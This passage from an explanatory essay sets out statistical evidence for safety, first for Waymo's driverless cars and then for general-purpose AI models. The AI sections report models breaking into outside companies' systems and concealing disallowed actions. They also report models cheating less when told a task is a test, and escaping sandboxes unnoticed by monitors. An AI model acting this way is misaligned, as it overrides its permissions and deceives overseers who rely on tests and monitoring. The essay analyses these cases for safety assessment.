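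| Failures would enter the record | Likely for major bursts, though single databases miss some | Almost certain for fatal crashes, less so for near misses | Very likely for major core damage, uneven for component faults |

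## Driverless cars tested against the same conditions

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars must cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they are as safe as American drivers. They applied the rule of three to the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At 25 miles an hour, that rate is one death per 3.7 million hours, so a driverless car has a far easier target than an aircraft system that must fail less than once in a billion hours. But a hundred cars driving day and night at that speed would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and Google's whole test fleet had covered about 1.3 million at the time of the report.

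Showing an improvement takes much longer, because assessors have to tell a real difference from luck. Suppose the fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human one. Over 5 billion miles, the fleet should have about 43 deaths, compared with 54 for human drivers. Chance typically shifts a count by about its square root, or 6.6 deaths here, so a gap of 11 deaths is just enough to show an improvement with 95% confidence. But about half the time, the fleet would have more than 43 deaths and fail the test. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an 80% chance of passing takes 11 billion miles. For a 5% improvement, the same chance takes 215 billion miles.

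*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that these calculations, and similar ones by Mobileye and Volvo, use a bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. Kalra and Paddock's 20% example involves enough deaths for the curve to work, but a fleet much safer than human drivers might have only a few. An exact calculation gives these requirements:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
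|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 5 | 965 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion |

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so testing a fleet's injury rate takes fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and a fleet could show that its own rate is no higher by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury.

### Waymo's injury record

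Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same counties, using police reports and official estimates of mileage. The benchmark leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The crash counts below are calculated from its published differences and percentages, and the intervals treat the human benchmark as exact.

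| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Human crashes over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers after 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. That is about two crashes where human drivers would have had about 12. With so few crashes, the true reduction could have been anywhere from roughly 40% to 98%. Waymo has since applied the same method to almost five times the distance, and the range is now much narrower.

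The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, made its own comparison. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. These rates imply about 64 Waymo crashes and a reduction of between 60% and 76%. The institute's crash rate for Waymo is almost twice the company's rate for injury crashes, so the institute probably also counted milder crashes, for which Waymo's advantage may be smaller. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception, although Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there.

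Waymo's benchmark depends on an estimate that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, which Waymo uses to raise the human injury rate. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it does not show how Waymo's cars would compare with sober, attentive drivers.

Empty cars could also exaggerate the benefit, because they have nobody inside to injure, whereas a human-driven car always has a driver. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and Waymo's reduction in crashes that deploy an airbag is just as large as its reduction in crashes that injure someone. None of these objections comes close to explaining the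 difference in injuries.

Waymo's advantage also varies with the type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, while human drivers would have had 169. Front-to-rear collisions account for about half of Waymo's injury crashes, so its overall rate depends heavily on how its cars and the drivers around them behave when one vehicle slows down.

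### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its cars were involved in at least two fatal crashes in 2025. In January, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another vehicle. In September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck the rider.

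Two deaths in 271 million miles is a rate of 0.7 per 100 million miles, but the 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 2.7. Waymo could therefore be ten times safer than the national average or more than twice as dangerous. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo because a death in a crash between one of its cars and a human-driven car counts entirely against Waymo's miles, while the national rate spreads such a death over the miles of both vehicles.

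If only deaths that the driverless car caused are counted, Waymo's record may still contain none, and the rule of three would then give an upper bound of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. But the human benchmark would also have to leave out deaths that other road users caused, so it would be lower too.

A fleet that has had two deaths needs 578 million miles to show that it beats the 2013 national death rate. Waymo reported in an earlier update that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it would need roughly another year and a half without a death to reach 578 million miles, and about 50 years to reach 11 billion.

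The low rate of serious injuries is a reason to expect fewer deaths, provided that serious-injury crashes and fatal crashes have similar causes. Waymo also points out that its cars do not speed, drink or get distracted, which are leading causes of fatal crashes. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This supports a favourable prior, but the simulations covered only crashes that human drivers had already had, so they could not reveal new kinds of fatal crash that only a driverless car would cause.

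### Exposure by city, road and weather

More driving brings more crashes even if the cars improve. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while its rate per mile fell. But an average rate can hide how little the cars have driven in some places. The table covers crashes with a serious injury or death.

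| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo crashes | 95% upper bound per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 2 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, meaning it had none. Human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, with a 15% chance of none. The upper bound on Waymo's serious crash rate there is above the human rate, so the record does not yet show that Waymo is safer in Atlanta. Waymo also had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance, so that record is strong evidence that Waymo is safer there.

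These cities get little or no snow, and Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to publish a comparison for freeway driving. Its record therefore provides almost no evidence about driving in snow or on freeways. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars travel only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

Rare conditions inside a familiar city raise the same problem. If 1% of Waymo's miles were in heavy rain, that would be 2.7 million miles. Even if Waymo had no serious crashes in those miles, the upper bound on its serious crash rate in heavy rain would be 1.1 per million miles, five times the average human rate.

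Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose keeping a separate record for each combination of conditions. For example, rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night make eight combinations. Engineers estimate how often a component fails in each one, then weight the estimates by how common the combinations are. Herd and colleagues tried this on a program that detects pedestrians in images from cars. The separate estimates revealed weak spots and gaps in the data that a single failure rate had hidden. However, dividing a record into more parts leaves less exposure in each, so there may not be enough evidence to judge reliability in some conditions, such as windy, rainy nights.

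### New software

Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same, as Lorenzo Strigini points out in a discussion quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo, however, combines crashes and miles from all its software and hardware versions. It defends this by noting that recent miles make up most of the total, and that dividing the record would weaken the statistics. Researchers also commonly pool several manufacturers' systems when they study a technology such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how many crashes Waymo has prevented so far, but it doesn't establish how safe this month's software is.

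With a large fleet, common failures in each version show up quickly. In six weeks at 4 million miles a week, human drivers would have about 90 injury crashes, while Waymo's past rate implies 16. An update that made its cars as bad as human drivers would soon be obvious. But if an update doubled the rate of serious crashes, the expected number over those six weeks would rise only from about 0.3 to 0.5, too small a change to detect from crashes alone. Waymo's claim that an update is safe therefore depends mostly on its assessment of each version before release.

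### Faults that every car shares

In the autumn of 2025, the Austin school district reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses about 20 times when the buses had stopped to let children on or off. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, had already opened an investigation after a video showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta. In December, Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles, having already updated it in November. But the district reported further violations after the update, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation.

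These violations did not affect Waymo's crash rates, because none of them was a crash. Cameras on the buses recorded them, and the district complained. Waymo's total mileage also overstates how often its cars were tested in this situation, since most miles do not include a stopped school bus. If 20 illegal passes injured nobody, the chance that the next one would injure someone could still be as high as 15%, by the rule of three.

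Human drivers pass school buses illegally too, but one driver's mistake is weak evidence about what other drivers will do. When every car runs the same software, a mistake by one car suggests that the others could make it too. Shared software also lets engineers correct every car at once, but the violations after the November update show that they still have to check whether the correction worked.

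A change in the surroundings can also affect many cars at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo said that its cars could cross junctions with dark signals but sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation, and that so many requests arrived at once that responses were slow. Millions of miles on ordinary days had hardly tested how the system would handle such a surge, because requests then arrive at different times.

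### What operators disclose

Since 2021, NHTSA has required operators of driverless cars to report crashes. An amended order, which took effect after 16 June 2025 (Waymo, 2025), raised the amount of damage that makes a minor crash reportable, so a later fall in total reports could reflect the new rule rather than fewer crashes. Operators must still report any crash in which someone alleges an injury or an airbag deploys, so counts of those crashes are more reliable for comparisons over time.

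Waymo's reporting sensitivity for injury crashes is probably high. Its cars record their surroundings continuously, and in 41% of the collisions it reported, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile an hour. A company that reports such slight contacts is unlikely to overlook many injuries. The count of serious-injury crashes is a little less certain, because Waymo leaves a crash out of that category until it has a police report confirming the severity. Even if ten more crashes turned out to be serious, Waymo's total would be 13, compared with 58 for human drivers.

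Operators do not always report crashes fully. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-car company, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA and later paid a $1.5 million penalty.

Tesla discloses much less than Waymo. It began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car who could intervene. That year, it asked NHTSA to withhold the descriptions in its crash reports. Tesla also publishes collision rates for customers who use its driver-assistance system, but those drivers must supervise the car. Most software mistakes lead to a crash only if the driver fails to correct them, so the rates measure the software and the driver together.

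Some companies count how often a human driver has to take over. Zhao and colleagues think the trend in these takeovers is useful for planning but should not be the basis for safety decisions. Fewer takeovers might mean that the software has improved, or that the people supervising it have become less alert.

Salako and Muhammad (2026) write in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that missing descriptions matter most once failures have occurred. They consider a safety monitor that repeatedly decides whether to let a driverless car continue or to intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. A poor log might record that it failed but not which mistake it made.

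In one example, an assessor is 90% sure that the monitor makes fewer than about one mistake in 9 billion decisions, and wants 95% confidence in a weaker claim. Ignoring the difference between the two kinds of mistake doesn't matter while the record is clean. Then the monitor makes one mistake after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who ignores the difference would ask for roughly 10 billion more correct decisions before restoring the 95% confidence, while one who takes it into account would need about 10 trillion.

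The gap is so large because the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor almost never makes that particular mistake. If so, seeing it once is strong evidence that the monitor is bad. To handle this, Salako and Muhammad calculate the confidence for every possible combination of mistakes and use the lowest result. Their exact figures depend on very pessimistic priors, and they model missing labels but not wrong ones. Labels can also be wrong in practice, because when the monitor brakes and no crash follows, engineers can only reconstruct whether the car would otherwise have crashed.

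### Expanding in stages

A company cannot drive hundreds of millions of miles before it carries its first passenger. In 2022, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini proposed a partial solution called confidence bootstrapping. The operator starts with a small deployment, and each stage without a failure provides evidence for a slightly larger one. At each stage, the assessor uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate a minimum probability that the cars will operate without a failure for a limited period ahead. The assessor therefore does not have to show at the start that the car will be safe for its whole life.

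A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose an assessor has a justified probability θ that the car has no fault that could cause the failure in question. If it does have one, the assessor knows nothing about how often the failure would occur. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty car would have survived the miles so far, and let the next stage be *r* times as long as all the driving before it. Then

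P(no failure in the next stage) = [θ + (1 − θ)*x*^(1 + *r*)] / [θ + (1 − θ)*x*]

The assessor uses whichever value of *x* makes this probability lowest. With θ at 90%, the results are:

| Length of the next stage | Lowest chance of completing it without a failure |
|---|---|
| First stage, with no earlier driving | 90% |
| Nine times all previous driving | 92.9% |
| Equal to all previous driving | 97.4% |
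| One-tenth of all previous driving | 99.6% |

An assessor with the flat prior from earlier would give only a 50% chance of doubling a clean record without a failure. Smaller stages are safer because a fault that causes frequent failures would probably have caused one already, while a fault that causes rare failures probably won't cause one for a little longer. Smaller stages also limit the harm, because the operator learns about the worst faults while few of its cars are on the road.

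Waymo has expanded in a broadly similar way. eWeek reports that its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months. If the doubling is steady, each five months of driving roughly equals all the driving before it. Growth in mileage has since slowed, with total mileage rising by about 23% between March and June 2026.

The calculation assumes that the next stage is like the earlier ones, but companies often grow by entering new cities. Zhao and colleagues add a second city to their example of the confident assessor, who needs 69 million death-free miles. If the assessor is 99% sure that the second city is no more dangerous than the first, the car needs another 19 million death-free miles there. If the assessor is only 80% sure, the car needs 170 million. An operator that doubles its fleet in a familiar city therefore has a much stronger case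 than one that doubles it by expanding to a city with snow.

### Which conditions Waymo meets

Waymo's record on injury crashes on city streets is strong evidence of reliability, because the fleet has driven enough miles, the crash reporting is good enough, and the advantage over human drivers is too big for flaws in the benchmark to explain. Frequent software updates are a smaller problem for these crashes, because a few weeks of driving can show whether the rate has risen sharply. Waymo's serious-injury record is also strong evidence for the fleet as a whole, but not for Atlanta or for any single software version.

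Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to meet the exposure condition for deaths, and knowledge of how its cars fail cannot make up for this as it can for a steel tank. The driving software learns much of its behaviour from data, so engineers have no equivalent of the law of crack growth for calculating how close it is to failing. They can use simulations and simpler backup systems to justify a better prior, but Waymo will still need hundreds of millions more miles. For rare events that affect the whole fleet at once, such as a citywide power cut, the number of events matters more than the number of miles, and there have been very few.

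## General-purpose AI models tested against the same conditions

A Waymo car only drives, and people can usually tell when it has crashed. A general-purpose AI model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can answer homework questions, write software or work as an agent that carries out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. Its failures range from a wrong date to a break-in at a real company, so no single record covers them all.

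The failures that most concern developers have not happened yet, so the case for safety rests on tests, knowledge of how they trained the model, and the clean record of models already in use. Anthropic's risk reports, for example, deal largely with sabotage, which the company defines as autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

### How developers use deployment history

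Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) begins its case that sabotage is unlikely with a section titled "Experience with prior models". In the same section of its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argues that the model is similar enough to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in training and capabilities to make dangerous hidden goals very unlikely. In a risk update for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) added a section on how people use its models.

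Anthropic had been more cautious about such evidence in an earlier pilot report on Claude Opus 4. It left out most of what it had learned since releasing the model, because it wanted an argument that would also apply to later models (Anthropic, 2025).

Outside reviewers also treat deployment history as evidence. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists impressions from public use among its evidence about what Opus 4.6 could do. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff to answer that question.

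Developers also learn from using their own models. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and runs auditing agents that look for misbehaviour. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with those companies' permission.

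Bayes' rule shows how much a few clean weeks can add. Let *q* be the chance that a dangerous model would have caused a visible major incident by now. If a safe model would not have caused one, the clean weeks multiply the odds that the model is safe by 1/(1 − *q*). An assessor who was 95% sure before release ends up as follows:

| Chance that a dangerous model would have revealed itself | Confidence after the clean weeks |
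|---|---|
| 90% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 97.4% |
| 5% | 95.2% |

There is good reason to think *q* is high for some dangers. Real users make a far wider range of requests than any tester could invent, and some try hard to make the model misbehave. Developers can also store complete transcripts of what a model received and produced, and search them again when they learn of a new kind of failure, whereas airlines have no equivalent record of most near misses.

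The argument works best for harmful tendencies that appear across many situations. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report calls these pervasive, and distinguishes them from context-dependent tendencies, which appear only under conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. The blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) agrees that people would probably have noticed a pervasive tendency by now, but says the case against context-dependent ones is little more than "our experience suggests this". For context-dependent tendencies, *q* may be close to zero, because the triggering conditions may never have arisen.

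### Many conversations, few dangerous tasks

More than a billion people use general-purpose AI models, so exposure to everyday requests is enormous. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a model has 10 billion conversations in a year, and that the failure is an unprovoked threat against the user. Even if users report only one threat in 1,000, a year without a report gives an upper bound of

3 / (0.001 × 10 billion) = 3 per 10 million conversations

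As a second hypothetical example, suppose that banks let agents running the same model release payments without a person's approval, and that a failure is a payment the agent deliberately misdirects. After 5,000 tasks without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.06%. If the banks then give the agents a million tasks a year, that record is compatible with as many as 600 misdirected payments a year. If only 50 of the 5,000 tasks gave the agent a chance to misdirect money unnoticed, the bound for tasks of that kind is about 6%.

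The 10 billion conversations do not lower either agent's bound. They are like the sprinkler's years without a fire, because a chatbot that cannot move money has no opportunity to steal it. Developers who report billions of requests therefore need to say how many gave the model the access and opportunity to cause the failure in question.

Wide use can also turn a very rare failure into a regular one. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which reproduces findings about Mythos Preview, reports that earlier versions of the model took disallowed actions and tried to conceal them in less than 0.001% of interactions. If the rate were one in 100,000, a test of 1,000 interactions would have about a 1% chance of containing a case. Agents handling a million interactions a day would produce about ten cases daily.

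Copies of a model also share its faults, as aircraft of one type share a design mistake. Their outputs vary a little because models choose words partly at random, but every copy has the same chance of failing a given task. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company's website in four separate runs of cybersecurity tests that accidentally gave models internet access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026). Counting those runs as four independent failures would overstate the evidence, as would counting many clean runs of one easy task as independent successes.

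People who attack these models make the problem worse because, unlike the weather an aircraft flies through, they search for weaknesses. A person who finds a request that defeats a model's safeguards can publish it, and thousands of others can use it the next day. A situation absent from the past record may then become common within a day.

### New versions every few months

Anthropic went from Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to Mythos 5.2 in November, with several other models in between. METR judged that scale and training had changed enough even between Opus 4.5 and 4.6 that the older model's behaviour could not give strong assurance about the newer one. It asked Anthropic for experiments showing that changes of that size had not altered similar behaviour before.

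A small outside test shows how much behaviour can change between model versions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two successive Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2, the widely available version of Mythos 5.2, in 34%. Using the older model's rate as an estimate for the newer one would have overstated its cheating by about two-thirds.

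A newer model can also behave worse than earlier ones under the same conditions. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested in a scenario that had also been used on earlier models. Its predecessors' clean records would have been poor evidence that it was safe.

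The records of earlier versions support trust in a new one only if there is good reason to believe it is no worse. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, eight updates without a harmful one justify 90% confidence in the next, and one harmful update among the eight lowers that to 80%. Both figures assume that the next update is like the earlier ones, which is doubtful when a developer is trying to make each model much more capable than the last.

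Under proven-in-use rules like aviation's, each new version of a model would start a new record. Few versions would then stay in service long enough to build up a useful record on high-stakes tasks.

### Tests with unintended conditions

A model's operating conditions can change even when the model does not, and the developer may be mistaken about them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. One outside company had built all the tests. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

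Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three of the incidents. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) reports that they involved six runs, or one in 23,500. Four of those runs involved attacks on the same company, so counting incidents is safer. That gives one incident per 47,000 runs, and allowing for chance, the true rate was very likely between one per 16,000 and one per 228,000.

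That rate does not apply directly to the products customers use. Anthropic explains that the models had their safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that normally guard against misuse. Someone who cites deployment history as evidence of reliability can fairly say that released models are better protected.

But released models do not always run with their protections on either. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons help did not run on 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months. Those chats cannot count as exposure for a claim about a model with its filters on.

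Deliberately giving agents internet access produced a much higher failure rate. AISI ran 122 cybersecurity tests with seven models in July 2026, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them, or 8% of tests (95% interval about 4% to 15%). AISI counted milder actions as well as serious ones, so its rate and Anthropic's measure different failures. Still, a low rate in tests where most models never used the internet was weak evidence of how they would behave if they did.

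METR identified another condition that could change even if the model stayed the same. Anthropic's case partly assumes that the model operates within Anthropic's own safeguards. Another company might have weaker safeguards and give the model more opportunities for sabotage, so METR recommended stating explicitly that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale.

### Which incidents reach the record

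Lawmakers have begun to require incident reports, but mainly for events that caused or nearly caused severe harm. The table compares three laws with a public list of incidents.

| Source of reports | What it covers | Deadline | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury after loss of control or tampering with a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some deception of the developer outside tests | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Break-ins that injure nobody, and most misbehaviour during tests |
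| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents at large developers | 72 hours | Lesser incidents and smaller developers |
| The EU's AI Act | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights | Without undue delay, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Near misses that caused no serious harm |
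| METR's public list of agent incidents | Cases where an agent knowingly exceeded its task or hid what it did | None | Anything that nobody noticed or disclosed |

SB 53 would probably not have required a report of the first three incidents that Anthropic found, because nobody was hurt and the models did not deceive Anthropic to defeat its controls. American air traffic controllers, by contrast, must report a suspected loss of separation between aircraft even if nothing happens afterwards.

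Deadlines also don't help with an incident that the developer has not found. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, and the company discovered it in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Its first search had missed a set of runs with internet access. The Next Web points out that reporting duties begin only when a company knows about an incident, so a 72-hour deadline would have started in August, seven months after the event.

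Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no further incident of similar severity. The strength of this evidence depends more on the share of incidents the search would find than on the number of transcripts it covered. The search found all four known incidents again, but a search that finds only 47% of incidents would have a 5% chance of doing the same, so this result alone cannot show that the search misses few. The result is even weaker evidence if the people who designed the search had the known incidents in mind.

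Many developers also use automated monitors, programs or other models that watch an agent as it works. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives figures from AISI's tests. A monitor that saw only the model's actions had to catch attempts to leave a simulated sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 got out without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

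The monitor's sensitivity to those attempts was therefore 55% at most. The model refused to try in 64% of episodes, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. A record would still be useful evidence at a sensitivity of 55%, which would not quite double the upper bound. The rapid fall in sensitivity is a larger concern, because an assessor who used last year's figure with this year's model would be too confident.

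Monitors often also read a model's written reasoning, and training can make that reasoning less informative. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 100 of 1,000 tasks and admits 90 of them in its reasoning. Its developer then penalises admitted shortcuts during training, after which the model takes 80 and admits 40. Shortcuts counted from the reasoning would fall by more than half, although the true fall was only 20%, because the share the model admitted dropped from 90% to 50%.

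METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 incidents in which an agent both exceeded its task and hid something. In five of them, the agent's steps could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent on the list effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that did erase its logs would be much less likely to appear on the list, so the finding is weaker evidence about incidents that nobody has found.

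### Explaining failures and forecasting rare ones

Knowing how a model fails could make up for missing exposure, as knowing about metal fatigue does for an aircraft cabin. Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model to find out why it produces a particular output. For years, many of them hoped to describe a model's mechanisms completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's team has shifted towards work that can help safety within 6 to 18 months, including tracing the causes of particular incidents and watching a model's internal activity for signs of misbehaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith) describes a similar shift at Google DeepMind.

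These methods can help investigators after a failure, much as a laboratory examination of a broken part does. They can show which features of a situation drove a model's choice, or that its internal activity does not match its written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already uses this kind of analysis in its investigations.

Engineers can use Paris's law to estimate how many load cycles a cracked part will survive, but nobody can yet examine a model's internal activity and calculate how many tasks it will complete before it sabotages one. If interpretability tools find nothing wrong, that is some reason for a more favorable prior, but it cannot replace most of the missing exposure.

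Statistics can sometimes extend a short test further. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic asked how a model's worst response changes as people send it more requests. For each test request they estimated *p*, the probability that it produces a specified bad behaviour. Most requests had a tiny *p*, but the highest value in a sample grew predictably as the sample did. After the transformation

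score = −ln(−ln *p*)

the highest score rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of requests.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the highest-scoring of 1,000 requests has a score of −2, which means that it produces the bad behaviour about 0.06% of the time. If the highest score rises by 0.5 with each tenfold increase in requests, the worst of a million will have a score of −0.5 and produce the behaviour 19% of the time. A developer could therefore use a test with no bad responses to anticipate a serious failure after release.

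Jones and colleagues made useful forecasts of behaviours such as giving dangerous chemical instructions, for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. Their method works only if the future requests come from the same mix as the test requests, the pattern among the worst requests continues, and someone specifies the bad behaviour in advance. The first condition does not hold for failures that appear only when an agent has a new tool or when no monitor is running.

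Common failures can at least show what kind of rare failure to expect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the summer's break-ins partly to two tendencies: reasoning that favours whatever the model is already doing, and a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic had described both in documents published with earlier models. Those milder cases were informative because they shared causes with the serious ones, but Anthropic could not tell from them how often a real break-in would follow.

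### Behaviour that depends on being observed

The fifth condition is that a system must not behave differently because it is being tested. This doesn't need stating for aircraft, because a wing cracks at the same rate whether or not anyone is inspecting it. Software can fail this condition. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to control their emissions properly only during laboratory tests. Engineers wrote that deception deliberately, but an AI model might learn something similar through training.

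AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of episodes in AISI's testing, the pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model that can both deceive people and recognise tests could look harmless to its evaluators and act differently after release.

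Suppose that a dangerous model fails on a share *p* of ordinary tasks, but recognises a share *a* of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its chance of passing *n* tests is

P(clean | dangerous) = (1 − (1 − *a*)*p*)ⁿ

The table shows how much evidence 1,000 tests without a failure provide if *p* is 1%, a safe model would always pass, and the assessor starts with even odds.

| Share of tests that the dangerous model recognises | Likelihood ratio in favour of "safe" | Resulting belief that the model is safe |
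|---|---|---|
| None | 23,000 | 99.996% |
| 50% | 150 | 99.3% |
| 90% | 2.7 | 73% |
| 96% | 1.5 | 60% |
| All | 1 | 50% |

If the model recognises 96% of the tests, 1,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 40 that it doesn't recognise. If it recognises all of them, the tests give the assessor no evidence of reliability, however many there are.

This is a worst case, not an estimate for Mythos 5.2. A model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, and can recognise a test without behaving differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls this consistent behaviour "evaluation invariance". Anthropic analysed Mythos 5.2's internal activity and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much better or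 worse those choices were than the ones the model would have made otherwise.

peralice has measured an effect on a small scale, by adding an opening line to the cheating task that described it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate hardly moved, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative, and they come from one artificial task. If they held more widely, a model that cheats in a third of ordinary runs would have a 23% chance of passing 20 announced tests in a row. Without the announcement, its chance would be about 1 in 4,000.

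Evaluation awareness also makes improvements harder to interpret. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when testers replayed the scenario from AISI's July incident, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or better recognition of tests explains the change. The fall in cheating from 57% for Fable 5.1 to 34% for Fable 5.2 may also reflect the newer model recognising some runs as tests without being told. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four leading models acting as coding assistants. This is reassuring to the extent that the models would have acted the same way in a real laboratory.

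#### Replies to the problem

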